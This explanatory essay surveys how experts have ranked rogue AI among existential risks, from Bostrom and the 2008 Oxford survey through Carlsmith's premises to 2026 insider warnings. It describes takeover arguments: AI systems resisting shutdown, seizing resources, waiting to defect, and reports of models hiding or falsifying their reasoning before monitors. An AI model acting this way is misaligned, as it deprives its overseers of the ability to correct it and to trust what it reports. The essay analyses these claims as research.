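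Bostrom left supervolcanoes off the list because he thought them too unlikely to end human life. Three years later the *Guardian* rated the chance of a supervolcano within 70 years as "very high". The two judgements are compatible, since the newspaper rated the chance of an eruption and Bostrom rated the chance of extinction. He ranked AI fourth on the same basis, so that ranking already takes account of whether a superintelligence will exist, whether its makers will give it the wrong goals and whether it will be powerful enough to kill everyone.

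Fourth place may still understate how dangerous Bostrom thought AI was, because the same failure appears again under shrieks. A "flawed superintelligence" that takes over and carries out its mistaken goals is second on that list, behind a takeover by a human mind copied into a computer. He thought that shrieks had a substantial probability, but he did not say how they compared with bangs, and he gave no numbers for combining the two entries into an overall ranking for AI. The AI entry under bangs also does not strictly fit his definition, because a superintelligence that killed everybody would itself be intelligent life from Earth.

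The paper gives only one probability, which covers all existential disasters together. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put it below 25%, and he set no deadline. He also warned that films distort people's judgement. Audiences often see heroes defeat invading robots but almost never see humanity die out without warning, so they may overrate the chance of a heroic victory and find sudden extinction far-fetched. This bias could lead people to overrate the familiar story of rogue AI and underrate the version in which nobody gets a chance to fight back.

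### The Oxford survey of 2008

Six years later, Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg collected numbers from other people. During the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford, from 17 to 20 July 2008, participants received an informal questionnaire that asked for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom published these median estimates:

| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
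|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
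| Extinction from any cause | n/a | n/a | 19% |

The experts ranked AI near the bottom or at the top of the table, depending on the severity of the outcome. At the million-death threshold, AI comes seventh of the eight dangers, ahead of only a nanotechnology accident. At the billion-death threshold, it is joint fifth with a natural pandemic. For extinction, it is joint first with nanotechnology weapons.

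Ranking the risks by expected deaths gives yet another order, with AI third. This calculation treats the median answers as if one respondent had given them all, and counts only the minimum toll in each band: a million, a billion, or the whole population, which was about 6.7 billion in 2008. For AI, those answers give a 5% chance of a disaster that kills between a million and a billion people, no chance of one that kills more but leaves survivors, and a 5% chance of extinction. That comes to at least 335 million expected deaths, compared with at least 529 million for all wars, 385 million for nanotechnology weapons, 214 million for engineered pandemics and 157 million for nuclear wars.

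AI's rank on this measure depends almost completely on a guess about extinction, which accounts for almost all of its 335 million expected deaths. If the imaginary respondent lowered the extinction figure from 5% to 1% and left the billion-death figure at 5%, AI's total would fall to about 107 million, putting it fifth. The total for nuclear wars is less sensitive to the extinction figure, because more than half of their expected deaths come from wars that leave survivors.

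### All or nothing

Dividing one column of the survey by another gives a rough idea of how respondents expected each disaster to unfold.

| Risk | Billion-death median ÷ million-death median | Extinction median ÷ billion-death median |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.33 | 0.2 |
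| All wars | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Nuclear wars | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.08 | 0.01 |

AI has the highest ratio in both columns. Its ratio of 1.0 for extinction suggests that respondents saw no natural stopping point between a billion deaths and human extinction. A war can end, and a disease can fail to reach remote islands, but a hostile superintelligence could keep looking for survivors. Respondents rated a billion deaths from AI only half as likely as a million, however, so they apparently could imagine people stopping an AI disaster if they acted early.

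For a single person, the ratio in the last column would be a *conditional probability*: the chance that a disaster kills everyone, given that it kills at least a billion. This doesn't hold for medians, which may come from different people. Three invented respondents show how far apart the two can be:

| Respondent | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
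| First | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Second | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Third | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The medians in the first two columns match the survey's figures for AI, and their ratio is 1.0. But only the second respondent thinks that a billion deaths would mean extinction, and the median conditional probability is 10%. The actual answers may have been much more uniform than these, but we can't tell from the published medians. People also tend to guess in round numbers, so someone who would have said 4% for extinction and 6% for a billion deaths after longer thought might well have written 5% for both.

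### Who answered, and what they left blank

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They did not report how many people answered or what fields they worked in. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes have presumably thought about the subject more than most, but they are also more likely to find it alarming. An asteroid specialist who attended would have had no special knowledge of AI.

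Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers, although they accepted that some people may have meant them as zero. This could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and three others leave the row blank because they think superintelligence is impossible this century. The median is 5% if the blanks are excluded and 1.5% if they are counted as zero. Few people would have meant zero for wars, so excluding blanks probably inflated the AI figure more than the war figures.

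The categories also overlap. The category for all wars includes nuclear wars, and a war might involve nanotechnology weapons or an engineered disease. Adding up the extinction medians therefore counts some disasters twice. The sum is 17.6%, close to the 19% that respondents gave for extinction from any cause, but the agreement is partly luck, because medians don't add up the way one person's probabilities do, and the list left out dangers that respondents named themselves, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters and asteroids. It would also be wrong to divide 5% by 19% and conclude that experts attributed a quarter of the total risk to AI.

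Splitting a danger into several rows can also change the order. Nanotechnology had two rows, weapons and accidents, and AI had one. Anyone who gave 5% to nanotechnology weapons would have to give at least 5% to weapons and accidents together, so a single nanotechnology row would have tied with AI or ranked above it. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a related problem, *unpacking bias*, which is the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when its parts are described separately. They also mentioned the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. This would raise estimates for wars and pandemics more than for AI, unless people draw on examples from films.

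The AI question was about the total killed by superintelligent AI. This is narrower than rogue AI because it excludes deaths caused by less capable systems, but also wider because it includes deaths caused by a superintelligence that obeyed a murderous government. The answers also combine the chance that superintelligence will exist with the chance that it will kill. A respondent who thought superintelligence was 50% likely to exist by 2100, and answered 5% for extinction, believed that it would have a 10% chance of causing extinction if it existed. Another who thought it was 10% likely to exist, and also answered 5%, would put that chance at 50%. The Oxford questionnaire had no question about dates, but Müller and Bostrom later asked experts about them directly.

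Respondents also disagreed about what to do about AI. When Sandberg and Bostrom invited advice for policymakers, several people recommended nuclear disarmament, and defences against biological attack drew much interest. Some wanted governments to avoid funding research on AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have the technology first and could use it against other catastrophes.

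### Sandberg's five threats

In May 2014 Sandberg published a list of his own. Sandberg (2014), in *The five biggest threats to human existence*, numbered them as follows:

1. nuclear war
2. an engineered pandemic
3. superintelligence
4. nanotechnology
5. unknown unknowns

He called nuclear war the biggest threat, but he did not say that he had numbered the other four by rank. Of the five, he thought superintelligence the most likely to "either be massive or just a mirage". Nobody knew whether software could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. It might, because programmers can run software on faster machines, spread it over many computers and test new versions quickly. But civilisation as a whole might already be improving at the fastest possible rate, in which case there would be no sudden jump.

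The uncertainty about nuclear war is different, because Sandberg could at least make a rough calculation. He assumed that a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis happens once every 69 years and has a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. That gives a chance of one in 207 a year, which he rounded to one in 200. He found it implausible that the true figure was much below one in 1,000. Over a century, a yearly chance of one in 200 comes to about 39%, and one in 1,000 to about 10%. The Oxford median of 30% for nuclear wars that kill at least a million people before 2100 is between the two.

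A nuclear war would not necessarily cause extinction, though. Even a nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years, would probably leave scattered survivors. In a question-and-answer session that month, *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain*, Sandberg (2014) considered a 10% or a 1% chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Combined with his two yearly rates, these give a chance of extinction through nuclear war of about 0.1% to 4% a century. The Oxford respondents had given superintelligent AI a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, slightly above that range.

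Sandberg's choice of nuclear war as the top threat therefore doesn't follow from his arithmetic and the survey he had helped to run. He may have thought the survey's AI figure was too high. More likely, he was ranking threats partly by how soon they could happen. In the same session he called nuclear war the biggest *direct* threat, expected biological threats to grow in the near future, and thought that nanotechnology and AI "might be really risky" later on. In 2014, nuclear weapons could already kill hundreds of millions of people, and no superintelligence existed. A ranking for the whole century could still have put AI first.

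### Twelve risks in 2015

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published a more systematic comparison, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). Pamlin and Armstrong selected dangers from scientific literature and the priorities of leading organisations, then discussed the selection at two workshops. They included only dangers that people could do something about, which ruled out nearby gamma-ray bursts. They defined "infinite impact" as the end of human life or a permanent collapse of civilisation with great suffering. A lesser disaster crosses the "infinite threshold" if it could set off a chain of events leading to that outcome. The threshold is similar in scale to a billion deaths but has no exact number attached.

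The table shows the 2015 estimates next to the 2008 median estimates of extinction risk for the closest category. The 2015 estimates cover 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200.

| Danger | Infinite threshold, 2015 | Infinite impact, 2015 | Extinction, 2008 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 5% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | n/a |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | n/a |
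| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 2% (engineered pandemic) |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 5% (weapons) |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | n/a |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.05% (natural) |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | n/a |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Global system collapse | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Bad global governance | n/a | n/a | n/a |

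Pamlin and Armstrong define risk as probability multiplied by impact, but any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so the risks can be ranked only by probability. For infinite impact, AI ranks first unless its true probability is below 0.1%, in the lowest hundredth of the range. At the threshold, it ranks first only if its probability is above 5%. At 0%, it would rank last on both measures.

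AI has the same estimate at both levels, just as its Oxford medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were equal. Armstrong, who wrote the chapter describing the dangers, argued that an extremely intelligent AI is unusual because it is more likely to cause extinction than a smaller disaster. He reasoned that it would turn on people only if it expected to win, and would otherwise remain part of society. If it could bring down civilisation, it could also hunt down the survivors.

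This argument depends on an AI that is far more capable than people and can wait for the right moment. In the same chapter, Armstrong described cases that don't fit it. If extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, many AI systems of different abilities might exist side by side, and none could defeat everybody. People might also contain an attack by a less intelligent system, or by one that had to act before it was ready. In such cases, AI could kill many people without bringing humanity close to extinction. If these cases had counted for much in the estimate, AI's figure for the threshold would have been higher than its figure for infinite impact.

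Pamlin, who wrote the chapter on probabilities, acknowledged that the AI figure was weak. He said less was known about AI than about any other danger, and contrasted the rigorous calculations for asteroids with "guesstimates by interested experts" for AI. The only estimates came from a small group, many of whom were passionate about the subject. Pamlin and Armstrong described all their numbers as placeholders to be improved by better methods.

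Pamlin and Armstrong cited two sources for the AI estimate: the 2008 Oxford survey, and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel on the probability of friendly and unfriendly AI, together with its comments. Their range of 0–10% is therefore not independent support for the survey's 5%, which is its exact midpoint. Their figures for nuclear war and engineered disease are 200 times lower than the survey's extinction medians, and those for nanotechnology and natural pandemics are 500 times lower. They should have been higher, because infinite impact is a broader category that includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Pamlin and Armstrong also cited the Oxford survey for nanotechnology and synthetic biology, but along with other sources, and they settled on much smaller numbers. AI had tied with nanotechnology weapons in 2008 but was far ahead by 2015, mainly because the estimates for the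 other risks had fallen.

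## The case for ranking rogue AI near the top

People who rank rogue AI near the top have no past cases to draw on, so they rely on a five-step argument that several writers developed over about four decades. First, machines may improve themselves far beyond human ability. Second, high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Third, almost any goal gives a machine reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. Fourth, people find it hard to give a machine exactly the goal they mean. Fifth, a serious failure may leave nobody able to correct it.

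### The five steps

The first step comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

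This argument, which the technology site Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", shows only that the improvement could start. How far it goes depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder. If every generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, the machines are nearly seven times as capable after 20 generations. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

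Good did not see the machine mainly as a threat. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", although he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

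Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with any final goal", so great intelligence would not guarantee that Good's machine had good intentions. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates the point with a program designed to lose at chess. More intelligence would make the program better at losing but would not lead it to conclude that it ought to win. Carlsmith (2021) also notes, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that "in principle" leaves room for strong tendencies in practice, so the machines people actually build might mostly have decent goals. The thesis removes one reason to expect safety, but it does not show that any machine will be hostile.

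Even a harmless goal can cause trouble. A machine that always chooses the action it expects to produce the most paperclips has no instinct for survival, but it predicts fewer paperclips if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, and more if it controls more metal and energy. It therefore has a reason to protect itself and its goal, and to acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) counted these tendencies among the "drives" he expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

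In a ten-minute talk on the paper, Omohundro applied the argument to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". The paper qualifies the claim, stating that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A machine with a reason to resist shutdown might still allow it, because its designers gave it a stronger reason to comply or because it had no way to resist.

Rogue AI differs from the other dangers on the lists mainly because a misaligned machine with enough ability might try to spread and might outwit the people containing it. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, as Carlsmith observes, but it does neither of these things.

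The drives are dangerous only if the goal behind them conflicts with what people want. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes one way a programmer might cause such a conflict, by mistakenly making a subgoal, something worth doing only as a means to something else, the machine's overriding goal. Modern training methods add a difficulty, because developers don't write the goal into the system. They search through many possible systems for one that scores well on a measurable test, and Carlsmith points out that they don't directly control or understand its objectives. A system whose goal is what the test was meant to measure and one whose goal is a high score could behave identically until somebody starts using them.

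Engineers usually deal with such mistakes by trial and error. Bostrom observed that people had learned to cope with epidemics, wars and car accidents this way because these had happened many times. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) opened by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He argued that trial and error could fail for AI, because a design may work while the machine is weak and fail only once it is powerful, when it may be able to stop its makers from repairing it. Carlsmith, like Armstrong, thought a misaligned system might behave well until open disobedience became worth the risk.

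Each step has a conceptual part, which people can check by reasoning, and an empirical part, which only evidence about real machines can settle.

| Step | Conceptual part | Empirical part |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | A machine better than people at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines | Whether anyone will build one, and whether each gain makes the next easier |
| Intelligence and goals | No level of intelligence rules out a bad goal | Which goals trained systems tend to acquire |
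| Resistance and resources | Survival and resources help with almost any long-term goal | Whether real systems plan far enough ahead to act on this |
| Specifying the goal | Different goals can produce the same test score | How often training produces the wrong goal, and whether developers can detect it |
| No second try | Nobody can correct a machine that is able to defeat every correction | Whether smaller failures come first, and whether people respond to them |

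The conceptual parts are hard to dispute, and the last is close to a tautology. They establish that a catastrophe is possible, but whether rogue AI ranks above nuclear war depends on the empirical questions in the right-hand column. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates some of these questions further. For instance, systems might pursue goals consistently over long periods without knowing whether they were in training or in use, and misaligned systems might not seek power.

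### Bill Joy and the slow route

A popular version of the argument appeared in April 2000, before most of the careful ones. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until the autumn of 1998, when Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that they might arrive soon.

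Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. In his first scenario, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, though nobody decides to give the machines power and the machines don't seize it. As society becomes more complex and the machines more intelligent, this continues until the decisions that keep everything running are too complex for any human. People could still switch the machines off, but they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide". In the second scenario, a tiny elite keeps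 control of the machines and no longer needs anybody else's work.

The first scenario is a passive loss of control and the second is misuse, so neither is necessarily a case of rogue AI. A passive loss of control can happen even if every machine does exactly what its makers intended. It doesn't require a wrong goal or a drive for self-protection, so most of the five steps don't apply to it.

Joy also quoted Moravec's economic version of the argument. After a land bridge joined the Americas, mammals from the north took only a few thousand years to displace almost all the southern marsupials. In a completely free market, Moravec expected robotic industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

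Joy's own argument was mainly about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, engineered organism or microscopic machine that can reproduce may become many. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could cause disasters that they could not have caused before. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as in 2000, which would be enough for the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec imagined.

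Readers convinced by Joy's essay that AI belonged near the top of a list might therefore have been worried about a runaway robot, a gradual surrender to machines, an oligarchy or a terrorist. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, was calmer about the idea of merging with robots, saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. But this offers little comfort about Kaczynski's first scenario, in which people lose control because they get used to the machines.

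### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Carlsmith estimated in April 2021 how likely misaligned AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, a probability that the five steps do not give. He considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

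Carlsmith divided the catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on all the earlier ones. The third column below gives the running product of these probabilities. The last column shows what the final product would be if that row's premise were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far | Result if certain |
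|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
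| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises.

The first two premises are about whether the machines will exist, the next three are about whether they will escape control, and the sixth is about how much humanity would lose. None of them is about the number of deaths, so the 5% refers to a different event from the Oxford survey's 5% for extinction through superintelligent AI. The two estimates also have different deadlines.

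Premises 3 and 5 have the lowest figures, so they leave the most room for the result to rise. Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40% because developers do not directly control the objectives of the systems they train, but might still remove most tendencies to seek power by training hard against the ones they can see. Systems might also pretend to be safer than they are, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that people would be looking out for. A reader who found these reassurances convincing and lowered premise 3 to 10% would get a final result of 1.3%, while raising it to 80% would give 10.3%.

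On premise 5, Carlsmith emphasised the gap between causing a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and disempowering everyone. After a trillion-dollar failure, governments might pass new laws or agree on a ban. Accidents helped curb nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have largely refrained from human cloning. But corrections might come too late if AI systems were improving very quickly, or if careful developers fell behind reckless ones.

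Powerful systems have arrived much sooner than the 2070 deadline required. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. Such results justify a much higher figure for premise 1 than 65%, but even certainty about premise 1 raises the final result only from 5.1% to 7.9%.

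In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note doesn't include revised figures for the premises. To reach 10% by changing only one premise, he would have had to raise premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to about 78%. Raising any other premise to 100% would not be enough. Smaller increases to several premises would also be enough. For example, raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% gives almost exactly 10%.

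Carlsmith asked readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to settle whether AI belongs just above or just below nuclear war. It is more useful for showing two people which premises they disagree about.

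### Is the chain too long, or are its links too strong?

Critics can argue that the 5% is too low or too high. Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look improbable by breaking it into many steps. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. Six steps at 90% give 53%, and twelve steps at 90% give 28%, even if the twelve describe the same event in finer detail.

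People may also judge the later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose somebody thinks AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If they are hard to control, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being true, and if they are easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances together gives about 9%. But the correct chance that all three are true is the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³, which is about 26%.

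Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong result because the premises share a cause. If premise 3 is true, the systems are probably the kind that are hard to control, so the probability of premise 4 should rise from 45% to 72%. If both are true, the probability of premise 5 should rise to 79%. Carlsmith's method allows for this because he asked for conditional probabilities, but it works only if the person answering revises each figure enough.

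The conclusion might also be true even if some of the premises are false. For example, a dangerous system might get out by accident even if nobody wanted to use it. Carlsmith accepted this and called the product of the premises' probabilities a lower bound on the probability of this type of catastrophe.

He was less willing to give up the chain of premises. Some events do depend on many conditions, and a forecaster who guesses in one go can easily overlook them. A bias in one method doesn't make another better. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The check is weak because he already knew the longer version's result and had tried to keep his figures consistent with it.

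A sceptic can argue that the probability given to every premise is too high. Companies might do most of their work with specialised systems that don't plan for themselves. Ordinary testing might expose most power-seeking before release, and the threat of lawsuits and regulation gives companies a reason to avoid doubtful systems. Early failures would probably serve as warnings. Somebody who accepted these points and halved the probabilities of only premises 3, 4 and 5 would get an overall probability of about 0.6%. Halving all six would give about 0.08%.

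Carlsmith raised two broader doubts about his own estimate. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. He had also chosen to work on existential risk, and he discussed it most with his friends and colleagues, who were much more worried than average. He tried to allow for both but admitted this was difficult.

His answer to the sceptic is mostly about competition. Many organisations will be able to build these systems, and some will be much less careful than others. If a safe system costs more or does less than a risky one, careful developers will fall behind, and the least careful may take the lead. Good testing by most companies therefore wouldn't be enough. He was pessimistic about international agreements to prevent this, given how countries had dealt with climate change.

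The objection about long chains is a good reason to suspect that multiplying the probabilities gives a lower figure than the person who estimated them should accept, but it can't establish that the estimates were right. Whether AI systems resist control, and whether developers notice and correct this, are empirical questions, and by 2026 there was far more evidence on them than Carlsmith had in 2021.

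### Who makes the case now

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hold the most pessimistic version of this view. In *The Problem*, a separate introduction, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, predict human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and note that AI took about a year to go from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. They think a superintelligence is "very likely" to behave as though it has goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that wrong goals would be lethal.

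If "very likely" means 95% and lethality also gets 95%, the three claims together multiply to 86%. Carlsmith's premises 3, 4 and 5, which play a similar role in his argument, multiply to about 10%. Part of the gap arises because Carlsmith's systems need not be superintelligent. Most of it must come from different views about how hard it is to give a machine the right goals and whether people could recover from a mistake. Bensinger and colleagues' prediction is also conditional, since they believe a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent the catastrophe.

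Employees of leading AI companies gave similar warnings in 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards an AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed that people in the industry really believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

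Hubinger's figure is at least twice the Oxford survey's median for extinction through superintelligent AI, even though it covers a period only about a ninth as long. He considered the risk from existing models low, so his estimate depends on what future systems will be able to do. His wording also covers any way AI might kill all humans, including misuse.

The number is a personal judgement, as people in the field admit. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had recently put the odds at 10–20% but said that anybody who gives a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

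Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

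He begins with Good's first step and estimates when it might happen. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve the systems that do the research. He considered the evidence very uncertain, but thought this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade.

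The second part of his case concerns goals. Developers train AI agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Christiano thought this could lead agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence, and that recent incidents had shown the risk was not just theoretical. If people built superintelligence without much more reliable alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die". The 15% is his estimate of the chance of losing control, so his estimate for at least a billion deaths must be lower, unless he thinks AI could kill that many in other ways.

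Christiano sounded more alarmed two months later, when he lectured in Toronto in November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. His earlier 15% estimate also allowed for companies or governments slowing development down. The two figures are compatible only if full-speed development was at most 30% likely, or less if slower development carried any risk. But he told the audience that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments intervened, so he had probably raised his estimate. He also called the previous three to six months extremely alarming.

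*We could be 12 months away from AIs* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano also gave one chance in three that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This estimate covers only whether such a system exists, while the coin-flip estimate also requires it to escape. On escape, he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

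On 24 November the news site Axios reported that such worries were common inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

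These sources' accounts are valuable because they have seen systems that outsiders have not. But they were also people willing to talk to a reporter about their fears, and "many employees" could mean a small minority or most of the staff. Carlsmith's doubt about his own circle may apply to them too. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and some of the people Mills interviewed accused their own executives of losing touch with the risks, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to promote a product.

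Their reports are mainly about control and include little about how many people would die. Mills notes that even the unreleased models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

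## The case for ranking it low or leaving it out

Someone may rank rogue AI near the bottom of a list because they think machines are unlikely to take over, or because they think a takeover would not be so terrible. Evidence about machines can change an estimate of likelihood, but it does little to settle whether a world without people would be a loss.

Most sceptics argue about likelihood. Some cite the low estimates of superforecasters or the physical difficulty of killing everyone, but the older arguments are about whether machines would escape control at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls one broad group of sceptical views the "replacement doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to replace workers by taking over many or most human tasks, without causing extinction or letting one country overpower all the others. Some expect almost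 complete automation, with people living on as consumers and owners of capital, so it is possible to rank rogue AI low and still expect AI to be very capable.

### Too far off to rank

Powell's joke in *Discover* about the missing smart robots had a more serious argument behind it, that people who forecast technology tend to get carried away. He recalled the excitement about virtual reality around 1989, when journalists called it electronic LSD and sociologists worried about the future of the species. The talk died down after people tried it and found it more like playing "Pac-Man with a bowling ball taped to your head". Justin Rattner, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, made much the same point in *Alas, mankind, we knew him …* (Smith, 2001), remembering that people in the 1950s expected flying cars and tourist rockets to the moon by 2000.

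Other specialists gave timescales for their doubts. Daniel Wolpert, who studies how the brain controls movement, was interviewed in the early 2010s for the Cambridge University Department of Engineering's *We ask the experts*. He said that no machine could yet recognise objects or speech as reliably as a person, and that real intelligence would need these abilities first. He said that expecting something close to human creative intelligence within 50 years "would be highly ambitious". In a 2014 essay, Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought so because people were confusing real progress in one part of the field with progress towards machines with wills of their own.

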